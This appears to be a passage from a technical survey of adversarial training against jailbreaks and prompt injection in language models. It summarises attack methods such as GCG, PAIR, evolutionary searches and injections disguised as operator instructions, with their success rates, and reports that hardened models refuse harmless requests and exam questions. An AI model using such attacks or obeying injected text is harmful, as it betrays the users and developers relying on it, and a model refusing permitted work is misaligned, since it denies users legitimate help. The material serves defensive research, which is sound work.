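The hand-written prompt worked on all three versions. It asked about an unusual part of the forbidden topic as a question of public policy and used none of the elaborate disguises found in jailbreak collections, so learning to spot disguises would not have helped a model refuse it. The apparent rise from 10% to 60% means little because the researchers adjusted the wording for each model and judged only ten answers from each. This failure differs from the purple case because the model may not have classed that part of the topic as forbidden.

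### StruQ and Meta-SecAlign under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and obtained success rates above 90% against most of them. Three of the 12 rely on training against existing attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign defend against prompt injection, which differs enough from jailbreaking that the results are only indirect evidence about refusals. In prompt injection, the user is innocent, and the attacker controls only some of the data that the model reads. The model should carry on with the user's task rather than refuse it. Because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself, the model has to judge who wrote a piece of text rather than whether a request is dangerous. A developer can help by marking untrusted data, but can't mark harmful requests in the same way.

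StruQ reserves special tokens to separate the user's instructions from the data, and filters those tokens out of incoming text so that attackers cannot forge them. It then trains a model on clean examples and on examples with injected instructions. Pandya and colleagues note that hand-written injections succeed against the trained model almost 0% of the time, but GCG succeeds about 60% of the time. An attacker model that Nasr and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case they tested. Most of its prompts were disguised as instructions from the system's operator.

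Meta-SecAlign's training data are also simple:

1. Take an instruction and its accompanying data from a general-purpose collection.
2. Insert an unrelated instruction at the beginning or end of the data.
3. Record the undefended model's answer to the original task, without the insertion, as the preferred answer.
4. Record its answer to the inserted instruction as the rejected answer.
5. Use preference training to make the first answer more likely than the second.

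The method has no step that searches for especially effective insertions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded against it 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues attacked it with an evolutionary search of up to 800 attempts per task, in which one language model writes variations on earlier attempts and another scores the results. The search succeeded on 96% of 80 tasks.

Compared with the undefended Llama 3.3 model on the same 80 tasks, training reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 35% to 5%, but that of the adaptive search only from 100% to 96%. When the search succeeded, it typically took 37 attempts after training, up from 14 before.

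Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues acknowledge that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and does not address jailbreaks. But its training gave some protection against the adaptive attack GCG. When they ran GCG on the same pair of models, with a different benchmark, its success rate fell from 98.1% to 47.1%.

### The argument from image classifiers

Nasr and colleagues see these failures as a repeat of what happened with images. They argue that training on precomputed or weak attacks did not generalise there, and that adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised inside the training loop. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack used in the loop. They conclude that withstanding a fixed set of attacks is not enough to call a defence robust.

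The image results support this argument when the attacker has the target's weights. In that setting, PubDef and cascade training gave little or no protection, while training on strong in-loop attacks gave a good deal. The results don't support it for attacks transferred from public models, where PubDef did better than in-loop training.

It also combines two differences, whether the attacks are fixed or in-loop and whether they are weak or strong. Kurakin and colleagues' training attacks were in-loop but weak, and iterative attacks still defeated their classifier. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign used training attacks that were both fixed and weak, so we can't tell which property caused their failure.

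### Strong attacks borrowed from another model

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two in *SecPO*. They first repeated the evolutionary search on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. The search succeeded on 81.3% of AgentDojo tasks without a defence and on 78.8% after Meta-SecAlign training, which confirms that training on simple attacks gave little protection against it.

They then built a much stronger training set. While training a small Llama 3.1 model, they used PAIR to find the best of 240 injections against the model's current state for each of about 19,000 examples. They then trained Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, on this fixed set of winning injections.

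The table shows how often three adaptive attacks succeeded against Qwen on 1,024 instruction-following examples. The evolutionary and tree searches could make 800 attempts per example. The third attack used a language model trained by reinforcement learning against each version of the target, and made ten attempts per example.

| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | Evolutionary search | Tree search | Trained attacker |
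|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Simple injections (Meta-SecAlign) | 93.7 | 90.1 | 94.0 |
| Borrowed strong injections | 60.9 | 46.5 | 6.5 |
| Borrowed strong injections, new loss | 13.3 | 12.5 | 1.8 |

Borrowed attacks alone reduced the success of the evolutionary search by about a third, and that of the trained attacker by far more. The larger step against the two searches came from changing the training loss to

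$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid\tilde{x})}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid\tilde{x})}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

- $x$ is now the clean input, and $\tilde{x}$ is the same input with an injection.
- $y_w$ is the preferred answer, and $y_l$ is the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_0$ under the frozen, undefended model.
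- $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant.

The loss is small when the model in training favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ by much more than the undefended model does. Ordinary preference training compares the two models on the attacked input $\tilde{x}$, which ties the new model to the undefended model's behaviour under attack, the behaviour the developer wants to remove. The new loss instead compares the model in training on $\tilde{x}$ with the undefended model on clean input. Each example still updates the weights in the same direction, but the examples in which the injection swayed the undefended model most now get more weight.

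With the new loss, training on the borrowed attacks protected Qwen about as well as it protected Llama, the model the attacks were made for, where the evolutionary search succeeded 12.3% of the time. With the old loss, the search succeeded 29.2% of the time against Llama and 60.9% against Qwen. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that a better loss can compensate for training on attacks made for a different model.

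These results qualify the claim that fixed attack sets do not generalise. After training against one search method, Qwen resisted three others, each run against its final weights. It also resisted instructions written into images, although its defensive training included none. The image attack failed in every test, with up to 1,600 attempts per test, but succeeded at least 77% of the time against the Meta-SecAlign version. Qwen had therefore not merely memorised the wording of its training attacks.

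But language models generated or revised the prompts for all the text attacks in the table, as they did for the training attacks. Human attackers may do better. In a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with over 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare people with the evolutionary search. The search succeeded in 69% of them. The injections that still worked on Qwen typically presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's own task.

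Resisting one adaptive attack also doesn't show that a defence will resist another. *SecOPD* (2026), another defence for Qwen3.6-27B, reports that the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time against it, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran the evolutionary search against SecOPD, and the search succeeded 86.7% of the time. When they replaced SecOPD's training attacks with their own borrowed set, the search's success rate fell to 34.4%.

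Nobody has shown that the approach works equally well for refusals. The closest counterpart of a clean input would be the plain harmful request, which a model usually refuses already. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies this idea by teaching a model to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the plain request inside it. The training set had 100 harmful requests with ready-made PAIR jailbreaks, and the test set had 100 others in the same format, so the test did not measure how the model responds to new attacks.

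### Attackers with limited effort

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power. In their view, a defence that can be broken by a cluster of processors running for 24 hours offers no real security. That is a sensible standard for judging whether a defence is sound, but developers also have to deal with attackers who will not spend a day on the problem. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors, separate models that screen for attacks, useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, even though their own search got past the detectors.

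Training on fixed attacks is at its best against people who copy jailbreaks. If a share $a$ of attempts comes from adaptive attackers and the rest from people reusing old attacks, the overall success rate is

$$(1-a)\,s_{\text{old}} + a\,s_{\text{new}},$$

where $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ are the success rates of the two kinds of attack. In the purple experiment, old strings worked on Llama-IT 98.9% of the time before adversarial training and never afterwards, while new strings worked 91.3% of the time. If one attempt in a hundred is adaptive, training reduces the overall success rate from about 99% to 0.9%.

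The calculation holds only until someone publishes a new attack string, which the developer then has to collect and train on. The value of the training depends on how quickly new attacks spread and how quickly the developer can respond.

A defence can also make each new attack more expensive. For Qwen3.6-27B, Chen, Peng and colleagues report that their training raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90 and the average number of queries from 109 to 227. The averages after training cover only seven successes in 80 tasks and leave out the other 73 searches, which used up their 800 attempts without success.

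Having to spend $35 would deter someone who is merely curious, but not a thief who expects to gain thousands. Meta-SecAlign raises the number of attempts an attacker needs from 14 to 37, which would deter hardly anyone. Extra attempts matter more against a commercial service, which can close a suspicious account, than against a downloaded model, which the attacker can probe in private.

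## Attacks generated against the model during training

The main alternative to training on a fixed attack set is to generate attacks against the model during training. This comes closer to the min-max formula, but it takes a lot of compute when each attack requires a search for a jailbreak string. Researchers first reduced the compute needed for the search, then replaced the search with changes to the numbers inside the model, which take only a few gradient calculations.

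### Searching for strings in every batch

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, presented an early method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) together with the benchmark. R2D2 uses GCG, which needed 20 minutes to find a single string for a model with 7 billion parameters. Starting each search from scratch would have been far too slow, so the researchers kept a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improved them a little at a time:

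1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each prompt against the current weights.
3. Update the weights to make a fixed refusal more likely on these prompts and the harmful answer less likely.
4. Include ordinary conversations in the same update, so that the model stays useful.
5. Every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool to keep the strings varied.

Training a Mistral model with R2D2 took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight high-end processors. The comparison model was Zephyr, which other developers had built from the same pretrained Mistral. GCG succeeded on 69.5% of requests with Zephyr and 5.5% with the R2D2 model. Jailbreak templates written by people succeeded on 66.0% and 13.6%, respectively.

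Attacks that reword the request did much better. PAIR's success rate fell only from 58.8% to 48.0%, and the rate for TAP, a related method that explores a tree of rewordings, fell only from 66.5% to 60.8%. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need several different kinds of attack. Ordinary refusal training might also have produced some of R2D2's gains, because Zephyr's developers had not trained it to refuse, and it complied with about 65% of plain harmful requests.

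### Changing embeddings instead of words

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the string search with embedding attacks, the kind used to test Circuit Breakers. Leaving out the weights on the terms, their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(\bar{y}\mid e(x)+\delta^*)+\log\pi_\theta(\hat{y}\mid e(x)+\delta^*)\Big], \qquad \delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\log\pi_\theta(\hat{y}\mid e(x)+\delta)$$

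- $x$ is a harmful request, and $e(x)$ is the list of its token embeddings.
- $\bar{y}$ is a refusal, and $\hat{y}$ is a harmful answer.
- $\delta$ is the attack, which adds a change $\delta_i$ to the embedding of token number $i$. No change may be larger than $\varepsilon$.
- $\delta^*$ is the attack that makes the harmful answer most likely.

One training step works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the harmful answer's log-probability with respect to the embeddings.
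2. Move each number in the embeddings a small, fixed distance in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely.
3. Repeat these two operations ten times, keeping the changes within the limit.
4. Leave the changes in place and update the weights, making the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
5. Train on ordinary conversations as well.

The limit was between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model.

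Each attack in Xhonneux and colleagues' method takes ten forward passes, which run the model, and ten backward passes, which compute gradients. Each R2D2 attack takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2's whole training takes at least 299 times as much computation as theirs. They assume that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500. With 500 updates, all else equal, R2D2 would still take about 75 times as much computation.

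Users of a chat service can send only text, so the researchers tested whether resistance to embedding attacks carries over to text attacks. They trained four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked them with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves new prompts from hand-written jailbreaks. The attacks' average success rate fell for every model. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr, compared with 40% against R2D2, but it still often worked against Mistral and Phi-3-mini.

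Xhonneux and colleagues tried a second version with a preference-training loss, and none of the three attacks succeeded against Phi-3-mini on the 40 test requests. Like the SecPO loss for prompt injection, this loss compares the model being trained, while under attack, with the original model on clean input. Training became unstable when the researchers attacked both models. Fine-tuning a Gemma model with the same loss but no attacks did not make it more robust, so the gain came from the attacks.

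Most of the harmful requests in the training data were commands, and the models learned to refuse commands. But they answered some of the same requests when a user began with "Could you please". Training on small changes around a command's embeddings evidently did not prepare them for a polite question. The R2D2 model had the same weakness.

Later tests also gave less favourable results. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR against the released Zephyr model three times, and the attack succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of the same 40 requests. The original figure of 10% is within this range, but a single run is an unreliable measure of a moderately robust model. At least one of five kinds of attack succeeded on an average of 55% of the requests.

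Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used gradients to push the internal states at four layers toward a harmful answer, and trained the model to refuse anyway. Combined with embedding attacks, this reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 19.7% to 0.9%. The success rate of an attack that writes the start of the answer fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. On Llama 2, the training took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks for the Llama 3 model by hand. In tests by Dékany's group, at least one attack worked on 40% of requests to the released model and 67.5% of requests to a version the group trained with the public code.

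### Removing the refusal direction

Embedding attacks still need a gradient search for every request. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the search with a single calculation using the refusal direction, which separates a model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. In three models, successful jailbreaks moved the internal state against this direction. Restoring the state's component along this direction to its usual value for harmful requests largely stopped the jailbreaks from working.

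Their training imitates a jailbreak by removing the signal:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{T}h + \bar{r}$$

- $h$ is the internal state at one layer, and $h'$ is the altered state.
- $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, so $\hat{r}\hat{r}^{T}h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along it.
- $\bar{r}$ is the average of that part over harmless prompts.

Suppose a state has two numbers, the refusal direction is the first one, and harmless prompts average 1 there. A harmful request with the state (7, 2) then becomes (1, 2). Along this direction, it now looks like an average harmless prompt, but its other information is unchanged.

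The objective is to refuse with or without the signal:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[z\log\pi_\theta(\bar{y}\mid h'(x))+(1-z)\log\pi_\theta(\bar{y}\mid h(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_u\mid u)\big]$$

Here $z$ is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, $u$ is an ordinary prompt and $y_u$ is a helpful answer to it. A training step has four parts:

1. If four updates have passed since the last calculation, recompute the refusal direction from a new sample of harmful and harmless prompts, because training changes the internal states.
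2. Decide at random, with equal chances, whether to alter the harmful requests in this batch.
3. If so, remove the refusal direction from their states in the last three-quarters of the layers.
4. Update the weights to make the refusals more likely, along with the helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three automatic judges. In the "Direction removed" attack, someone with the model's weights removes the refusal direction while the model is answering. The last column shows results for the new method. Yu and colleagues could not train Gemma with R2D2 because of memory and stability problems.

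| Model and attack | Original | Refusal training | R2D2 | Embedding attacks | Refusal direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B, GCG | 27.1 | 28.3 | 22.5 | 11.8 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 29.9 | 29.1 | 19.4 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, direction removed | 53.3 | 50.8 | 43.9 | 36.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, GCG | 63.5 | 57.5 | 22.7 | 19.9 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 69.7 | 43.4 | 39.5 | 45.7 | 21.8 |
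| Mistral 7B, direction removed | 85.6 | 70.0 | 44.6 | 67.2 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B, GCG | 61.4 | 54.7 | – | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 7B, PAIR | 38.4 | 29.5 | – | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 7B, direction removed | 92.8 | 44.2 | – | 64.4 | 18.8 |

The new method has its largest lead against the attack it trained on. Against PAIR, it also does better than embedding-attack training on all three models, while the two methods are close against GCG. Each training step takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for embedding-attack training. Yu and colleagues report a 1,700-fold reduction in computation compared with R2D2, which matches their count of forward passes. The reduction is about 1,000-fold if we also count backward passes.

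The method assumes that one direction, the refusal direction, approximates the worst attack on the model's internal states. As evidence, Yu and colleagues compared it with 99 random directions for each request and found that it was among the most damaging in the last few layers. But a state has thousands of dimensions, so a random direction rarely has much effect. Comparing the refusal direction with directions found by gradient search would have been a harder test.

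Some GCG strings still jailbroke the trained Llama 3, and often made it answer in Italian or in an informal dialect of English. These answers were very different from the standard English prompts used to compute the refusal direction, so Yu and colleagues propose computing it from more varied prompts.

### Borrowed rewordings with a fresh perturbation

All three methods that change internal numbers start from a list of harmful requests and explore the space around each one. Dékány and colleagues' method, MixAT, first moves to a different starting point. Another language model rewords the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the embedding attack then starts from the rewording:

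$$\tilde{e} = e(x') + \delta, \qquad x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

$\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewordings of $x$, and $\tilde{e}$ is the attacked input. Half of the batches use rewordings and half use the plain requests, because a model trained only on rewordings got worse at refusing the plain ones. The rewordings do not depend on the target model, but the perturbation $\delta$ is generated against that model's current weights.

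The table shows the percentage of 40 requests that got a harmful answer, either when asked plainly or under at least one of six attacks. Each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Original | Rewordings only | Embedding attacks only | Both (MixAT) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr 7B | 100.0 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 15.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0 | 70.0 | 82.5 | 25.0 |
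| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 67.5 | 82.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100.0 | 85.0 | 92.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 7.5 |

Each kind of training left the model vulnerable to a different attack. On Zephyr, training on rewordings cut PAIR's success rate from 97.5% to 15.0% but left GCG's at 55.0%. Training on embedding attacks cut GCG's to 12.5% but left PAIR's at 55.0%. With both kinds of training, PAIR never succeeded and GCG's success rate was 12.5%. The combination worked much less well on Mistral, where GCG still succeeded on 40% of requests.

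Applying embedding attacks to reworded requests also helps. When Dékány and colleagues instead used rewordings in some training batches and embedding attacks on plain requests in others, at least one attack worked on 22.5% of requests for Zephyr and 37.5% for Llama 3.

Another experiment tested whether the perturbations need to be recomputed as the model's weights change. A fixed version of MixAT computed all the training attacks on the original model before training began. This raised the share of requests that at least one attack could break from 15% to 25% for Zephyr and from 25% to 55% for Llama 3 (the paper's text gives figures up to 2.5 points lower). PAIR's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 2.5% to 30%. This is the most direct comparison of fixed and in-loop attacks on refusals so far, since little else differs between the two versions. The fixed attacks had the advantage of being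 computed on the target's own starting weights. Perturbations computed on another company's model would probably have protected it less, because changes to internal numbers rarely transfer between models.

Perturbations computed during training also cost little. Dékány and colleagues estimate that training Zephyr costs $8.90 on rewordings alone, $11.20 with MixAT, $20.00 with the earlier embedding method, which makes more than twice as many updates, and $192 with R2D2. Using only fixed text therefore saves about $2 on a model of this size, which weakens the cost argument for relying on borrowed attacks alone. Cost is still a reason to borrow the text itself, because adding even a small share of GCG strings, recomputed during training, raised the cost to about $80, though it reduced the share of breakable requests for Zephyr to 7.5%.

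Attack strings made against other models were a poor test of how well MixAT training worked. GCG strings made against three versions of Zephyr never worked on the Llama 3 model trained with MixAT, but GCG run directly on that model succeeded 22.5% of the time.

### Prompts from a diffusion model

Rewording requests with a fixed list of strategies produces only the kinds of prompt on the list. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) introduces distributional adversarial training (DAT) to cover more of the natural ways of asking for something harmful. DAT gets its prompts from a diffusion language model. Ordinary language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can start from an answer and produce a prompt that would lead to it.

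The researchers prepared the prompts as follows:

1. Take 100 kinds of harmful behaviour from HarmBench, each with the opening of a compliant answer.
2. Fix that answer and have LLaDA, a public diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, fill in 1,000 different prompts for it.
3. Try each prompt on the target model and score the reply for harmfulness.
4. Keep the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, or 1,600 in all.

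Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p(\cdot\mid\hat{y})}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(\hat{y}\mid e(\tilde{x})+\delta^*)-\log\pi_\theta(\bar{y}\mid e(\tilde{x})+\delta^*)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid u)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid u)\big)\big]$$

- $p(\cdot\mid\hat{y})$ is the diffusion model's distribution over prompts for the harmful answer $\hat{y}$, and $\tilde{x}$ is one of those prompts.
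- $\delta^*$ is the embedding attack, computed on the current weights as before.
- $\pi_0$ is the original model, and KL measures how far the trained model's predictions on an ordinary prompt $u$ have moved from the original ones.
- $\lambda$ sets the weight of this last term, which helps to preserve ordinary behaviour.

In each training step, the researchers take one of the saved prompts, attack its embeddings for 20 steps (40 for the larger model), and update the model's weights so that it refuses despite the attack. They put no practical limit on the size of the changes to the embeddings, so only the number of steps restricts the attack.

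The prompts come from another model, as in training on borrowed attacks, but the target helps to select them and the perturbation depends on the target's weights. Llama 3 resisted 78% of attacks from the diffusion model after training on the 16 most effective prompts, compared with 39% after training on the 16 least effective. Even a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%. This fits the expectation that a model learns little from prompts it already refuses.

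### What DAT adds

Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 behaviours from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. The table gives success rates in percent for Llama 3 8B. "Random edits" tries 1,000 copies of each request with scrambled letters and random capitals. "Diffusion prompts" uses the same technique as the training prompts. The last column counts a behaviour as broken if any of these attacks worked, or if any of 1,000 answers to the plain request was harmful.

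| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Embedding attacks | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit Breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

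Training on borrowed prompts alone left 88% of behaviours breakable, as did training on embedding attacks alone. The model trained on borrowed prompts resisted most diffusion prompts but was vulnerable to random edits, while diffusion prompts broke the model trained on embedding attacks, which had stopped every random edit. Combining the two reduced the share of breakable behaviours to 36%. On Qwen2.5 14B, DAT left 18% of behaviours breakable, compared with 93% for embedding attacks and 75% for MixAT. Like the other in-loop methods, DAT also made both models refuse more harmless requests.

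MixAT shows how one new attack can change a defence's reputation. In Dékány and colleagues' own tests of the version with GCG strings, at least one attack worked on 15% of requests for Llama 3 and 5% for Qwen. In the new test, these rates rose to 77% and 75%. The two tests use different requests and judges, but most of the rise must come from the diffusion prompts, since no other attack in the new test broke more than 5% of behaviours.

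Without the results for diffusion prompts, DAT would fall slightly behind MixAT on Llama 3. DAT had trained on prompts from the same technique, so including them gives it an advantage it would not have against an outside attacker. The model did learn more than a list of prompts, since the training and test behaviours came from different benchmarks. But a different source of natural prompts, such as long conversations with a human attacker, would be a much better test of whether DAT works against natural-language attacks in general.

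### A bound and its assumption

Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let $R(\theta)$ be the model's average loss over the prompts that would naturally lead to harmful answers, with the worst allowed perturbation added to each prompt. Let $R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)$ be the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid\hat{y}),\,p(\cdot\mid\hat{y})\big)\big]\le\tau,$$

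then

$$\big|R(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\tau.$$

Here $q(\cdot\mid\hat{y})$ is the natural distribution of prompts for the answer $\hat{y}$. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no prompts.

For each harmful answer, replacing one distribution of prompts with another changes the average of a quantity between $-M$ and $M$ by at most $2M$ times the distance between the distributions. Averaging this bound over the harmful answers proves the result.

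If $M$ is 5 and $\tau$ is 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 1. If $\tau$ is close to 1, the bound is about 10, which is useless because averages of numbers between −5 and 5 can never differ by more than 10. Nobody can measure $\tau$, since the natural distribution of harmful prompts is unknown. It may well be large, because two language models can differ slightly on each token and still give very different probabilities to a whole prompt.

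The training also departs from the theorem in how it selects prompts. The theorem covers the full distribution of prompts the diffusion model would write, while DAT keeps only the best 16 out of 1,000. This selection clearly helped in the experiments.

Even a small $\tau$ would guarantee only a good average over natural prompts, and the worst prompts can be too rare to affect that average much. The theorem for ensemble adversarial training on images had a similar weakness, because it too required a distance that no developer could check. The case for DAT therefore depends on its experiments, in which using 16 diffusion prompts per behaviour instead of one reduced the diffusion attack's success rate on Llama 3 from 54% to 22%.

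### Does robustness carry over to other attacks?

The experiments above cover a few models of similar size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in the Pythia family. They worked mostly with classifiers built from language models, such as a spam detector. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so the results do not depend on a judge's idea of harm, but they are only indirect evidence about refusals.

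In each round of training, the researchers attacked 200 examples using the current model, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. Five rounds reduced the attack success rate on several tasks from over 90% to below 20%.

How well this robustness carried over depended on the attack:

- **From a stronger attack to a weaker one.** Models trained on GCG strings also resisted BEAST, a weaker search that builds a string one token at a time. This held at every size.
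- **From a weaker attack to a stronger one.** Training on random tokens gave little protection against GCG. Its success rate fell from over 95% to below 75% for small models, and larger models benefited less.
- **To a new position.** The training strings came at the end of the text. Large models kept most of their robustness when the string was nine-tenths of the way through, but small models did not. When the string came first, models of every size lost most of the protection.

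The first two results favour training against the strongest attack that is practical to run in the loop. The third suggests that even training against a strong attack mainly teaches a model to resist attacks of the same form. The training did not protect the model when the attack string was moved to the front of the prompt, which is a small change compared with turning it into a story or a polite question.

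Howe and colleagues also asked who gains when both sides spend more on computation. For a fixed model and a fixed attack success rate of 2%, their results on the spam task follow roughly

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,b}, \qquad b<1,$$

where $C_{\text{defence}}$ is the computation spent on adversarial training and $C_{\text{attack}}$ is what the attacker must spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time. If $b$ were 0.5, doubling the defender's spending would raise the attacker's by only about 41%. The exponent was below 1 at every size they studied, and the defender did even worse against attacks that were not in the training.

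Larger models learned from fewer attacked examples but needed more computation to reach the same robustness. They also took more computation to attack, and the balance shifted in the defender's favour as size increased. Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might eventually require more computation to attack than to defend, but this is an extrapolation from classifiers and short attack strings. It may also overestimate the computation needed for defence, because the training attacks came from GCG, and attacks on embeddings or internal states need far less computation.

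## What hardened refusals cost

The fourth premise of the argument for refusals is that training on borrowed attacks has only small drawbacks. The possible drawbacks are lower scores on ordinary tasks, more refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal), and the computation needed for training. These can differ in size for the same defence.

### Lost accuracy in image classifiers

Any harm a defence does to an image classifier's normal performance shows up directly as errors on clean images, because a classifier cannot refuse. On ImageNet, ensemble adversarial training raised the error rate on clean images by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points compared with single-step training on the classifier's own attacks.

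PubDef, which Sitawarin and colleagues trained only on attacks from public models, lost 1.8 points of clean ImageNet accuracy. The best public classifier of the same design with ordinary adversarial training lost 17.4 points. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, PubDef lost 5.3 points and a classifier with ordinary adversarial training lost 12.7.

Training on attacks from other models reduced clean accuracy less partly because PubDef had a narrower goal. It doesn't resist an attacker who has its weights. Single-step training on a classifier's own attacks also lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by at most 0.2 points, but it gave no real protection against such an attacker either. The large losses occurred in classifiers that resisted strong attacks on themselves.

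### Tests that leave no room for refusal

Xhonneux and colleagues point out that a model could reject most requests in conversation and still score well on MMLU and ARC. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is a common check on whether training has damaged a language model's knowledge, but testers normally run it without the chat template. On ARC, a set of school science questions, a refusal cannot register because the tester only compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers.

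To check this, they put 100 MMLU questions from each subject inside the chat template and counted refusals. They also wrote 40 plainly harmless requests, such as one for a story, as commands in the style of the harmful training requests. The table includes MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation scored out of 10. The "preference loss" version was trained without harmless data.

| Model and training | MMLU score | MT-Bench | Harmless commands answered | MMLU questions refused in chat (of 5,700) |
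|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5% | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini, embedding attacks | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65% | 20 |
| Phi-3-mini, embedding attacks with preference loss | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90% | 2 |
| Zephyr, original | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100% | 0 |
| Zephyr, embedding attacks | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99% | 217 |
| R2D2, string search in every batch | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5% | 308 |

The R2D2 model scored slightly higher than Zephyr on MMLU, but it refused more than half of the harmless commands. It had learned to refuse the imperative form, so it would tell a story when the user began with "Could you please" but not when ordered to.

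The 40 commands also did not reveal some over-refusal. A Zephyr model trained on embedding attacks answered nearly all of them but refused 217 exam questions in chat. The reported 99% answer rate on the commands cannot be exact, since each command counts for 2.5 percentage points.

Knowledge scores sometimes fell too. Xhonneux and colleagues call the losses on MMLU and ARC marginal, but a small Gemma model's score on the easier ARC questions fell from 71.4 to 60.5. The seven Gemma models they trained with different settings ranged from robust but useless to slightly more useful than the original but less robust.

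The format of a question also affects refusals outside adversarial training. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models judged whether texts were offensive, and several refused more often when the prompt did not force them to choose an answer. Without that requirement, Llama 2 13B refused 74.3% of the time and Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7%.

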